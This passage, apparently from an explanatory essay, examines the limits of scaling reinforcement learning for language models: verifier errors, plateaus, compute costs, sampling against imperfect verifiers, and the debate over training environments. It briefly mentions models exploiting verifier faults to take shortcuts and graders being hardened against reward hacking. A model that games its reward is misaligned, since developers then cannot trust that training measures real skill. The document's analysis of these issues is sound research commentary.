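| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Not always faster |
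| A different rule for limiting updates (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Rose by a large margin | CISPO was faster in the final method |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Rose | Slower at first |
| More problems per update | Rose | Slower at first |
| A much larger model | Rose a great deal | Passed the small model with a sixth of its computation |
| Generating new attempts while updating the weights | Hardly changed | Much faster |
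| Another way of scaling the advantages | Hardly changed | Little difference |

The more precise arithmetic raised the limit by 9 percentage points while the verifier stayed the same, which shows how easily one could blame the reward for a plateau it did not cause. One program generated the attempts and another calculated the updates, and with less precise arithmetic, rounding made them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so the rounding distorted it.

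No single choice sets the limit, though. Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a method they call ScaleRL, then undid one setting at a time. Most versions had a similar limit, even the one without the more precise arithmetic, and differed mainly in speed. The study is inconsistent about problem selection. It lists this among the choices that mainly affect speed, yet in one comparison, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the limit.

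These experiments barely test signal quality. Khatri and colleagues found a higher limit when they left out groups whose attempts all earned the same reward and so gave no signal. But they did not compare accurate verifiers with inaccurate ones, and they left denser rewards and more elaborate verifiers to future work. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists verifier quality as one factor that can change the limit. That is plausible, but the sigmoid it takes from Khatri and colleagues cannot establish it. The short runs by Rad and colleagues also did not settle whether random errors lower the limit.

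According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers could usually trace a plateau to problems that were too easy, to problems that were practically impossible, or to faults in the verifier or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. The first two causes can occur even with a perfect verifier. The report adds that when the signal is degraded, more training steps are inefficient and learning eventually "plateaus at a noise floor".

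Errors in the verifier can also create an apparent limit. If a checker rejects 7% of correct answers and researchers also use it to measure progress, even a model that solves every problem will score only 93%. This could matter for models that score near the top of a test, but it would explain little of a limit of 0.61.

Shen and colleagues' experiments show that pre-training affects how much models gain from reward training, even when the reward is exact. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move matched the known solution. The better a model predicted human moves before reward training, the higher it scored afterwards, and models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reward training.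 For the one model size with enough data to fit a sigmoid, the curve's upper limit was also higher with more pre-training.

On hard puzzles, training sometimes made the model more likely to play correct moves it had almost never played before, and sometimes made it more likely to play a wrong move it already favoured. The wrong move received no reward on its own puzzle, so it probably became more likely through updates on other puzzles, which change the same weights and can have this effect even when the reward is exact.

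### The price of further progress

Even without a limit, further gains may take too much computation to be practical. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compared using more computation for reward training with letting the finished model think for longer. It used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times as much computation per answer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reward training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart, which included o3, showed a rise from about 26% to 88% over roughly a 10,000-fold increase in training.

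Ord then estimated how much more computation reward training would need to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. Each step had taken about 100 times as much pre-training computation, which others had estimated is equivalent to using about 1,000 times as much computation per answer. For the same gain, reward training needs twice as many tenfold increases as computation per answer does, so matching one step would take about 1,000², or one million, times as much reward training computation.

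At first, developers could greatly increase reward training without adding much to total training computation, because it was such a small part of the total. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek's R1-Zero run at 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training. If reward training grows from 1% to 10% of pre-training computation, the total rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to this point and might have one more tenfold increase left that would add little to the total.

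His estimate is rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axes of the o1 charts, and most of the evidence on training came from one mathematics competition. The estimate also assumes that methods stay about as efficient as they were, but Khatri and colleagues found large differences between methods in use at the time.

Ord linked the poor returns to how little information a reward contains, but readers pointed out that a constant inefficiency would not make the curve shallower. If reward training always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pre-training, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but be just as steep. For the curve to be shallower, the inefficiency has to grow during training, which could happen if attempts get longer. In the R1-Zero run, the average attempt grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If the length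 of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of steps, total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computation allows only 10 times as many steps. Ord agreed that a constant inefficiency did not fit the slope, and thought that growing attempts might explain part of it.

Developers could respond by limiting the length of attempts, but Khatri and colleagues found that longer attempts raised the level at which performance plateaus. Another reply to Ord was that models were overfitting the training problems because developers had increased computation faster than their supply of good problems. In that case, better data would make performance rise faster with computation. Reward training can also teach skills that are missing from ordinary text, which a comparison based on the AIME does not measure.

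### Sampling many answers and keeping one

Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from computation at the time of answering. One way to use it is to sample many answers and keep one that a verifier accepts. A measure like pass@k assumes that the verifier is perfect. With an imperfect one, if the errors are random and the pass rate on a problem is p,

share of accepted answers that are correct = p(1 − FN) / [p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP]

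where FN and FP are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but they do not make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

Suppose a model has a 50% pass rate on 60 of 100 problems and a 1% pass rate on the other 40. The verifier accepts every correct answer. The model submits the first answer the verifier accepts, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. The table shows how many problems the model gets right on average.

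| Attempts allowed per problem | No wrong answers accepted | 0.5% of wrong answers accepted | 5% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 100 | 85 | 81 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 86 | 64 |

When the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, only 17% of the accepted answers to the hard problems are right, so going from 100 attempts to 1,000 brings no improvement. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.5% raises the final score from 64 to 86. False negatives do less harm. If a verifier never accepted a wrong answer but rejected half of the correct ones, the model would need about twice as many attempts.

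The verifier with a 5% false positive rate has a Youden's index of 0.95, which is excellent for training. Training averages over many attempts, so random false positives mostly cancel out, but a user who keeps a single answer doesn't benefit from this averaging. The limit is even lower if the verifier always accepts a particular mistake that the model often makes.

### Games and formal proofs

The game-playing programs that Douglas cited had exact rewards, and Zheng and colleagues cite two studies in which AlphaZero's Elo rating rose predictably with computation. But AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong and every game without a draw produced a win as well as a loss. It never faced a long series of failures, as a language model does on a problem far beyond its ability. AlphaZero also learned by imitating the results of its own search, so its success does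 not show that an exact reward at the end is enough. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with exact rewards but without such search, and the models rarely solved the hardest puzzles, though they were also small and briefly trained.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a method based on AlphaZero to proofs in the formal language Lean. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Some solutions took up to three days of computing. Such long searches make sense with a proof checker because it accepts almost no false proofs (see the first column of results in the table).

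Lean checks only the proof, so people had to translate the Olympiad problems correctly by hand. A failed proof does not show whether the statement is false or how close the attempt came, so the reward is exact but sparse. Mathematicians also have to decide which statements are worth proving, and a proof checker does not reward choosing well.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended research

If signal quality decides what models learn, they should improve faster on mathematics and programming than on work that can't be checked automatically. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that AI systems' abilities on easily checked tasks would exceed their usefulness in real work, although he expected that usefulness to be high as well.

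A gap between checkable tasks and open-ended projects would be weak evidence about signal quality, because developers have also been training models on checkable tasks for longer and have used more of them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks for language models, and one said that the work began with mathematics and code, which were still the most plentiful tasks. A mathematics problem is cheap to produce because it needs no simulated software. Open-ended projects take longer than exam problems, so their rewards would be sparser even if the grading were always correct. Progress on them is also harder to measure, and some of it may go unrecorded.

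Research on AI itself shows how much developers' effort matters. Greenblatt told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems are especially good at AI research because companies are trying very hard to make them so, though he said the field also has properties that suit AI development. An exact score does not guarantee fast progress. The game Craftax measures performance exactly, yet the record that Zheng and colleagues' best player set in October 2026 was 54.0%.

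A fair test would change only the quality of the verdicts and hold effort, task length and pre-training constant, which comparisons between subjects cannot do.

### Whether better environments would bring a jump

Companies now train models in environments, which consist of tasks, the tools or simulated software needed to do them, and a grader. If weak environments have limited what models learn, better ones might produce a sudden improvement.

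Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, argue that scaling up reward training will lead to a jump in ability. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They compare reward training today with language models before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a model separately for each task. Training on enough varied text then produced a model that could handle new tasks from a few examples, and they expect training across thousands of environments to do the same.

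They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Raising reward training to the scale of pre-training would require tasks that would take a person roughly 10,000 years. They propose creating these tasks from existing software. A model would receive a detailed specification of a program and have to write one that behaves identically, so its work could be graded against the original. They admit that writing thorough tests for this is hard and that copying software differs from most real programming.

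Greenblatt agreed in September 2025 that better environments would matter, but he did not expect them to push progress above its existing trend. He argued that companies had already been improving their environments and that those improvements had contributed to the trend. Steady progress, in his view, normally consists of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. Moving more staff to environments would take them from other work that was probably almost as useful. He allowed that progress could jump if companies had so far gained little from good environments and these were a much better investment than the alternatives, but he saw no public evidence of that.

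Spending on training environments could increase. Greenblatt calculated that a billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Mechanize argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that paying $100 for a task makes little sense if the compute to train on it costs $2,400.

The interviews give some support to Greenblatt's expectation of gradual progress. Several people said that the hardest part was producing more tasks without lowering their quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader resistant to reward hacking. This work improves environments steadily and is hard to speed up. Automatic generation has since made quantity less of a problem, at least for environments where models learn to operate software. In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research report, Pandya,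 Gupta and colleagues (2026) write that recent systems produce such environments in bulk and that the bottleneck is now what each one contains, including whether it exercises the interactions that the model gets wrong.
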